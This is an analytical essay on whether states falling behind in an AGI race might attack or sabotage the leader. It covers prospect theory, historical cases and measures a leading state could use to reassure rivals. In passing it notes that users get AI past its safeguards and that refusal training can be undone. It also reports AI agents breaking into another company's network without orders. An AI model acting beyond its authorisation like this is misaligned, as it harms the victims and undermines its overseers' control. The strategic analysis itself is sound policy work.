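Both German and Japanese plans depended on the enemy responding slowly. Germany expected Russia to need several weeks before it could attack in strength, and Yamamoto expected at least six months to pass before American industry affected the war. A nuclear-armed enemy could destroy the attacker's cities within an hour, so leaders today could plan on early victories followed by a negotiated peace only if they were confident that the other side would not use its nuclear weapons.

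Relative decline should also frighten a nuclear-armed state less than it frightened Germany or Japan. The Japanese navy expected to fall from 70 to 30 percent of American tonnage and to lose its ability to defend the empire as a result. A state whose nuclear arsenal shrank as much relative to its rival's could still retaliate if enough of its weapons survived an attack.

The closest test came in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border. China had few nuclear weapons and little means of delivering them, but would clearly have more later. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union did not attack. Its restraint is encouraging, though the Soviet government may have been trying to frighten China into negotiating, and one case can't show how nuclear-armed states usually behave. Statistical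 studies can't help much, because there have been few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals and no preventive war between any of them.

This protection would weaken if leaders thought a rival's AI would soon be able to find and destroy their nuclear forces. Their position would then be more like Moltke's, because their defence might no longer work after a certain date. Unlike Moltke, though, they would still have to weigh retaliation from a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

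Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor also shows how a limited attack meant to gain time can backfire. The Japanese navy wanted to keep the American fleet away for about six months while Japan conquered South-East Asia, and it largely succeeded. But the attack also convinced Americans to fight until Japan surrendered. A lagging state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could likewise gain six months but make the rival far more determined to win the race and lead it to put the project under military protection.

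## Whether leaders gamble more when they expect to lose

If Japan's attack in 1941 was a gamble to avoid a certain loss, leaders who expect to lose a race for AGI might also attack even when waiting would be better for them on average. The earlier inequality doesn't account for this because it assumes that leaders weigh each outcome by its probability, which people in experiments often don't do.

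### Prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family, and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80 percent of people preferred the sure money. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

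Prospect theory explains such choices with four ideas:

- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now.
- A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion.
- Each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the step from losing 90 to losing 100 feels smaller than the step from losing nothing to losing 10. This is diminishing sensitivity.
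- People treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and moderate and large ones as smaller. This is probability weighting.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave these ideas a mathematical form. The value of a gain or loss of size x is

v = x^0.88 for a gain

v = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss

and the weight that people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

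where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The score of a gamble with one possible loss is the value of that loss multiplied by its weight. The table shows the weights for losses.

| Actual probability of the loss | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight people give it | 4% | 11% | 29% | 45% | 63% | 85% |

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles of up to $400 with sure amounts. The typical student considered an even chance of losing $100 about as bad as losing $42 for certain.

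### A certain defeat and an uncertain war

Suppose the leaders of a lagging state measure losses from their present position. They are sure that a rival will dominate them if they wait, which they count as a loss of 45. If they attack, they have an even chance of stopping the rival and losing nothing, or failing and losing 95. The expected loss is 45 from waiting and 47.5 from attacking, so leaders who weigh outcomes by their probability should wait.

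Prospect theory predicts that leaders will attack. Waiting brings a certain loss of 45, which has a value of −2.25 × 45^0.88, or about −64. Attacking brings an even chance of losing 95. That loss has a value of about −124, but leaders give an even chance a weight of only 0.454, so attacking scores about −56, which is better than waiting.

Diminishing sensitivity contributes to this result because a loss of 95 is 2.1 times as large as a loss of 45 but feels only 1.9 times as bad. Probability weighting also contributes, and either alone would be enough to produce the result. Loss aversion makes no difference here because every outcome is a loss or no change, so the factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores equally.

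Prospect theory moderately raises the risk that leaders would accept. Leaders who followed it would attack with up to about a 60 percent chance of failure, compared with 47 percent for leaders who weighed outcomes by their probability. Disagreement over how bad domination would be could easily matter more than this difference.

### When waiting is the gamble

Leaders might also see war as the certain loss and domination as the uncertain one, because an attack does immediate damage while the rival's AI programme might fail. Suppose that attacking would stop the rival at a certain loss of 20, and that waiting carries an even chance of domination, a loss of 45. Attacking now has the smaller expected loss, 20 against 22.5. But under prospect theory attacking scores about −31 and waiting about −29, so the theory predicts that the leaders will wait. They would attack only if they thought domination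 was more than about 56 percent likely, compared with 44 percent if they compared expected losses.

Prospect theory therefore predicts that leaders facing likely losses will favour the option that leaves them some chance of losing nothing, which is not always to attack. Early in a race for AGI, that option is usually to wait. If a breakthrough convinced leaders that waiting meant certain defeat, it could be to attack. This is another reason to think the risk of war could stay low for years and then rise sharply.

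People become cautious about losses when the probability is small, which is why they buy insurance. Suppose a government sees a 5 percent chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 500, and could remove the threat by sabotage, with a certain loss of 30. The expected loss from waiting is only 25. But the government gives the 5 percent chance a weight of about 11 percent, so waiting scores −59 and sabotage −45. An unlikely decisive advantage can thus influence policy more than its odds justify.

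A small risk of nuclear war gets the same extra weight. If waiting meant a certain loss of 30 and sabotage had a 5 percent chance of starting a war with a loss of 500, the same scores would favour waiting. The choice may depend largely on which of the two disasters officials have been discussing. Tversky and Kahneman add that people may greatly exaggerate very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are an example of the second.

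### Choosing the reference point

A lagging state's leaders might compare defeat with their present position, their country's past greatness, or the future they had expected. China's government calls its long-term aim "national rejuvenation", which combines lost greatness with expected greatness. Leaders might also have accepted that their country will be weaker, and measure gains and losses from that weaker position.

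The next table uses the earlier example of a certain defeat and an uncertain war, with the state's present position set at 50. Waiting leaves the state at 5, while attacking leaves it at either 50 or −45, with equal chances. The rows differ only in the reference point, so waiting has the higher expected value in all of them.

| Leaders' reference point | Waiting feels like | Attacking feels like | Score for waiting | Score for attacking | Choice |
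|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100: past greatness or an expected future | −95 | −50 or −145 | −124 | −120 | Attack |
| 50: present position | −45 | 0 or −95 | −64 | −56 | Attack |
| 25: decline partly accepted | −20 | +25 or −70 | −31 | −36 | Wait |
| 5: decline fully accepted | 0 | +45 or −50 | 0 | −20 | Wait |

Leaders choose to wait when their reference point is below about 33, a little over a third of the way from their present position to the one they expect under domination. Raising the reference point doesn't always strengthen their preference for attacking. The gap between the scores for attacking and waiting is narrower at 100 than at 50, because even a successful attack would feel like a loss.

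Loss aversion matters in the bottom two rows, where attacking could bring either a gain or a loss. In the 1992 experiment, people generally accepted a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain was at least twice the possible loss. The typical student wanted the chance to win $202 before risking a loss of $100. Leaders who feel secure will therefore usually refuse to gamble what they have on a war, even at favourable odds.

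The speed of the shift in power therefore matters psychologically as well as strategically. If a country falls behind over decades, its leaders and public have time to get used to a lower position. An intelligence explosion would give them only months, so leaders would probably still be comparing their position with parity when they had to decide whether to attack.

The political scientist Jack Levy argued in the 1990s that people adjust to gains much faster than to losses. When one state takes territory from another, the winner soon regards it as its own, while the loser still regards it as stolen. Both then think they are avoiding a loss, and both take greater risks. A lead in AI could have the same effect. Trump's AI Action Plan already refers to maintaining American dominance, so American leaders might see a return to parity as a loss, while Chinese leaders might see the American lead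 as one.

### How well the theory holds up

Later studies have tested much larger groups than the 25 students in the 1992 study, who would be a weak basis for predicting how governments behave. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions. They got the original result on 94 percent of the questions, though most effects were smaller than in 1979.

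The switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses is the result that matters most here, but it was also the least reliable. Ruggeri and colleagues found it in 73 percent of their tests across questions and countries, whereas the theory's other main effects appeared in all 19 countries. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* reports that the switch was also weaker in a repeat of a 1986 problem. The safe option was chosen by 84 percent of participants for gains and 56 percent for losses, so the prospect of loss made more people gamble, but not a majority.

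The pattern also appears when lives are at stake. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the problem described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* cites research that found this general pattern in many countries, with a stronger effect in richer ones.

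Almost all these choices were hypothetical or involved small sums. Tversky and Kahneman describe one exception, in which students in Beijing could win about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. On average, the students still valued a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little of the usual caution when the chance of winning was larger, and they had no money of their own to lose. The experiment is much better evidence that people overweight small probabilities than that they gamble to escape a large, real loss.

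Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that they were at least as prone to common errors as other people. The wording of a choice strongly affected the risks they took. Compared with non-politicians, they also stuck more firmly to policies described as the status quo and were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project.

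These habits could push a government in different directions. Attachment to the status quo favours waiting as long as peace is the existing policy. But once a government has begun a sabotage campaign, reluctance to abandon a failing project may lead it to escalate if the first attempts achieve little.

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment with senior officials and military officers attending a programme at Harvard. Participants he led to worry about losing status put more money into a failing investment, though feeling powerful partly protected them from this mistake. A government falling behind in AI may worry about losing status without feeling powerful.

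### Prospect theory and past crises

Rose McDermott applied the theory to American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). President Carter's popularity had fallen while Iran held American hostages, and in April 1980 he approved a complicated rescue mission that failed and left eight servicemen dead. During the Suez crisis of 1956, President Eisenhower was in a much stronger position and avoided military risks. McDermott concludes that Carter gambled because he saw himself as losing, while Eisenhower had more to protect.

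In *Balancing Risks* (2004), Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that great powers intervene in distant regions mainly to avoid losing power or prestige, and that they tend to persist when the intervention goes badly. His cases include Japan in 1940–41 and the United States in the Korean War. The Japanese case fits the theory well because Japan's leaders compared both options with the empire they already had.

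Germany in 1914 is harder to classify. Its leaders still had the stronger position but feared losing it in about three years, so they would count as losing only if they compared the future with the present. If they instead compared the present with the past, they were ahead, and the theory predicts caution. The theory has no rule for deciding which comparison they made.

### Objections

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this gap, writing that "no formal theory of framing is available". A historian has to infer the reference point that an experimenter would set by wording the question. A historian who already knows what a state did can say that its leaders had refused to accept their decline if it attacked, or that they had accepted it if it held back. Choosing the reference point afterwards would explain either decision in the table above.

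Analysts could reduce this problem by recording their judgement in advance, using speeches, plans and internal papers from before the crisis. For a race to AGI, they would check whether leaders describe parity as something they have, are owed or have already lost. Even then, officials in one government may use different baselines. A general may compare the future with today's military balance, while a finance minister compares it with last year's growth.

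Governments also decide in groups, while the experiments mostly tested individuals. Discussion often pushes a group further in the direction most members already favoured, which could make a frightened cabinet more willing to gamble. The decision also depends on how many ministers must agree. If each of nine ministers independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring an attack, a majority will favour it 73 percent of the time, but all nine will agree only about 1 percent of the time. A government that needs broad agreement can therefore be much more cautious than its members, unless they all share the same fear.

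The most serious objection to the historical cases is that ordinary calculation often explains the same choices. In the example of certain defeat, expected value favoured waiting by only 2.5. If leaders counted being dominated as a loss of 48 instead of 45, attacking would have the better expected value, and their choice would need no psychological explanation. Nobody can measure the value Japan's leaders placed on their empire that precisely. Scott Sagan's view that they knowingly chose the lesser evil fits the historical record about as well as prospect theory does.

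Experiments can separate the explanations by changing how a choice is described while keeping its outcomes the same. A researcher could give officials a scenario in which their country is about to lose an AI race, then tell half of them how much of its present position the country would lose and the other half how much it would keep. If those who read about the loss were more willing to attack, expected value could not explain the difference.

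## What a leading state could promise its rivals

Leaders who think defeat is certain may gamble to escape it, so a leading state can make itself safer by persuading its rivals that defeat is unlikely or would be bearable. It could do this by giving up its lead. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could instead keep its lead and show restraint, meaning it would choose not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They think it would be very hard to reassure rivals who were sure the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy them, but much easier to reassure rivals with ordinary doubts.

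### Why a promise might not last

A promise made today would have to bind the leading state after it has become far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The United States now needs trading partners and allies, and it fears nuclear retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage would weaken these reasons for behaving well, and it could also make today's penalties trivial. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, a fine worth 10 percent of present output would equal 1 percent of the new total.

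A government's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. In their model, a rival that trusts the present government will still attack if the chance of such a change is higher than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated.

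Suppose the rival would lose 30 units of value from war and 100 from being dominated, so that it prefers peace as long as the chance of domination is below 30 percent. If each four-year presidential term carries a 10 percent chance of bringing in a government that would abuse its power to dominate the rival, the chance of at least one such government is 27 percent over three terms and 34 percent over four. The rival should hold back if it expects to catch up within 12 years, but not if it expects to need 16.

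### Putting a price on a broken promise

An aggressive government would promise restraint just as readily as a peaceful one, so a promise alone is weak evidence of peaceful intent. A state can make its promise more believable by accepting a loss, and Patell and Guest consider four kinds. In the table, a decisive advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive government, which would use it to dominate the rival, and nothing extra to a peaceful one. Each side would lose 30 in a preventive war.

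| Kind of cost | When the leading state pays | Illustration | Cost needed to restrain an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break | At least 100 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An expensive gesture of goodwill | No amount works |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments to an international fund | No amount works |
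| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third country holds | At least 100 |

Sunk costs fail to show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive one would accept them too. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid a war in which it would lose 30. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and later gain 100 from domination. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

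A state that ties its hands is penalized only if it breaks its promise. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking it, before any penalty. With a penalty of 60, it would still come out 40 ahead. With a penalty of 100 or more, it would have no reason to break the promise, and the rival would be safe without having to find out which kind of government it faced. But damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish a state that dominated them.

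A reducible cost doesn't depend on public opinion, because the state loses something material. Patell and Guest consider it one of the more promising options. But the cost would still have to be enormous, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

### Removing the option

A leading state could also try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI that can't design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that could do these things but would always refuse, even if its own government gave the order. A rival that was certain of either would not need to fear domination if it lost the race.

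Developers don't yet know how to build AI like that. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also undo its training to refuse requests at little cost, so the United States would have to prove that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. Inspectors would also have to rule out secret models, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

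Even an AI that never worked on weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. Preventing this could mean giving up much of what makes AI useful. An AI with built-in limits might also help build a successor without them. Developers could try to make each generation refuse to do so, but they would then find it harder to correct a system with faulty goals. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

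### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest propose a package of less ambitious measures. They think no single one would be enough, but several together might be.

Regular diplomacy would let American officials explain what they want AI for and point to benefits that others would share, such as cures for diseases. If the talks continued for years, each meeting would give the rival new evidence about American intentions. Diplomats could also find out whether the rival believed American promises, which they might otherwise learn only when it attacked. But it would be hard to reassure the rival this way, because an aggressive government would say the same things.

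Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter. But AI systems don't always follow their specifications, and developers could change the specifications. The government could make such changes slower and more visible by requiring a public process for them and by limiting access to versions of the AI without the restrictions.

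Limits built into hardware would be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict which capabilities an AI could have. The technology may take several years to develop, which could be too late. It also would not stop an otherwise harmless AI from contributing to military research.

Congress could make it harder for a president to order an attack alone. Presidents have sometimes used force without congressional approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, by arguing that the operations were too limited to need it. A new law worded like a 2014 bill might not cover an attack by AI-directed weapons, which could involve no troops and be over in a day. That bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. The rules on covert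 action also have gaps, since the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances.

The president could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could let more members of Congress examine its most secret weapons programmes. But if the United States adopted new rules on AI weapons, a rival might conclude that the weapons were nearly ready and become more frightened.

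A promise from Washington would have to cover American companies too. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

If these measures were not enough, the United States could put assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest think AI chips might suit this purpose. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

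Chips have an advantage over money because the United States would never need to take them back. If its money were due back on a fixed date, it could attack the day after. But an amount large enough to restrain a state with powerful AI might be far more than Congress would approve. An aggressive United States might also seize the chips by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they are not sure that it should.

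They also discuss weapons that could not start a war. A missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace would only have to track its own location, which is much simpler than determining who had attacked first. But such a missile would be useless for retaliation, so the United States could not limit its whole nuclear arsenal this way, and the rival would still have reason to worry about the rest.

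### Why partial reassurance can be enough

A leading state doesn't have to convince its rival that it is harmless. In the opening example, leaders put 80 percent on each of three beliefs (that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that it would use it to destroy them). Their combined probability was 0.51, just above the 0.47 that justified a non-nuclear war. If American measures reduce the third belief to 50 percent, the combined probability falls to 0.32. Reducing that belief to just under 73 percent would be enough to bring the combined probability below the threshold.

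The same reassurance would achieve less as AI advanced. A breakthrough might convince the rival that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it. The rival's overall estimate of the risk would then depend only on what it expected the United States to do with that advantage, and a 50 percent chance of the worst would be above the threshold for attacking. Measures that had kept the peace for years could fail in the last few months before the United States gained the advantage, unless it strengthened them as the evidence of its lead grew.

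Reassurance is also much less likely to prevent sabotage. A covert operation that ended the threat and left the rival at 48 a year instead of 50 would be worthwhile for leaders who thought permanent domination was more than about 5 percent likely. If the other two beliefs stayed at 80 percent, the United States would have to convince those leaders that the chance of it abusing its advantage was no more than about 7 percent.

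### Benefits, balance and resilience

A leading state could also make second place better for its rival by sharing medicines, cheap energy or access to its AI. In the same example, the present is worth 50 a year, war 30 and domination 5. If the rival could count on at least 29 a year after losing the race, it would have no reason to start even a non-nuclear war. Karl Mueller's strategy of reassuring and rewarding a rival, from the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also relies on making peace look better, rather than making war look worse as a threat does.

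The rival would have to believe that the rewards would continue, but the leader could stop paying once the rival had lost its chance to attack. This is the power shift problem again. The rival could rely more on power stations or chips it had already received than on payments due in ten years. But if the leader handed over enough chips, it would also give up part of its lead.

Two states could instead develop AGI together and each receive a copy at the same time, so that neither fell behind. But each would worry that the other was using what it learned in a faster secret project. They could also keep separate programmes but hold their capabilities level. That would remove the fear of domination more reliably than any promise, but the leading state would have to give up its lead, and both would need a way to measure capabilities that are hard to observe.

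Mazarr wants the United States to stay at least level with its rivals while reassuring them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate. He suggests a mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, and American restraint in using each new AI capability. Rivals would then have a record to judge as American power grew, although the last increase in power could still be much larger than the earlier ones. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so he relies mainly on making the United States able to survive an attack and retaliate.

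Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends even less on trust. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

This strategy has the major advantage that it would work even if nobody believed anyone's promises, but it would do more to protect the leading state than to calm the lagging one. A lagging state would feel safer if it could also ride out the transition, with nuclear forces that the leader could not destroy. If American countermeasures became good enough to stop Chinese retaliation, the strategy would increase China's fear, which it was supposed to make harmless.

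### Two earlier offers

The United States has twice offered to share or give up a military advantage that its main rival feared. The Soviet Union accepted neither offer.

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority under the United Nations control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

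Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the bombs first. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would have known how to build more. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, so it could hope to end the American advantage without trusting anyone. A lagging state that expected to catch up in AI would have the same reason to refuse a leading state's offer.

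The second offer came from President Reagan, who proposed to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavík the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said he couldn't take the offer seriously because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. Reagan may well have been sincere, but he was due to leave office in January 1989, long before any shield could be ready, so a later president would have had to keep his promise.

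At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Gorbachev said he couldn't take Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology seriously because the United States wouldn't share even milking machines. Chinese leaders could similarly doubt an American offer to share the benefits of superintelligence if the United States were restricting the sale of AI chips.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China are now discussing AI, though mainly the dangers they share. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same two steps the next day but called the technology AI (quoted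 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* ("China and the US agree to establish an AI dialogue mechanism").

Accounts differ on whether the AI talks had already begun. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held the first session during trade talks just before the summit. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration placed the first meeting in November. The White House had promised a "next exchange" by November, and the word "next" fits the Chinese account better.

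Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He also said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both countries would gain from progress on these subjects, but none of them concerns what either would do with a decisive advantage, which is what a lagging state would most want to know.

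The incident channel could still prevent an accidental war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for sabotage. A prompt warning could help if Beijing believed it. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom points out that the September announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share.

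The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States led by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". He added that he "would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This comes close to refusing joint development, and it would make an offer to share benefits harder to believe.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage from the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi says the two countries should keep AI under human control, without mentioning military decisions. VOA's *US,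 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

Even a written agreement of this kind would not address the main fear, because it would forbid attacks that an AI launched by itself but not attacks that a president ordered with an AI's help.

Other American actions that week were less reassuring. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement in a July speech that AI should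 not be "a solo performance by a single country".

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He evidently meant this as reassurance, but it also illustrates the type shift problem, because his term ends in January 2029 and any decisive advantage might come later.

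The dialogue may matter more for what it could lead to. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways for each country to verify what the other is doing. Most of Patell and Guest's stronger measures lack verification, and the methods will take time to develop, so there is a good case for starting before either side needs them. IFP also wants the United States to tighten chip controls and extend its lead, and Chinese officials would probably give that at least as much weight as the offer to cooperate.

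### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in America's own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They are answering the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries, least of all while it is ahead. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying to win a nuclear war.

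This reply works well for a promise limited to other countries' survival. A government that never intends to destroy its rivals gives up little by making it harder to do so, and it can keep its economic lead and its ability to defend its allies. Patell and Guest propose, for example, a promise to use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, which would still let the United States use them to defend an ally. The reply works less well for escrow and hardware limits, which could expose American secrets or make the United States less able to respond to an attack.

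A rival that won an American promise about its survival by hinting at preventive war might also hint at war again to win concessions on Taiwan or trade. Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger and suggest concentrating on methods that can guarantee respect for sovereignty but would be little use for enforcing other demands. They leave open how to design such methods.
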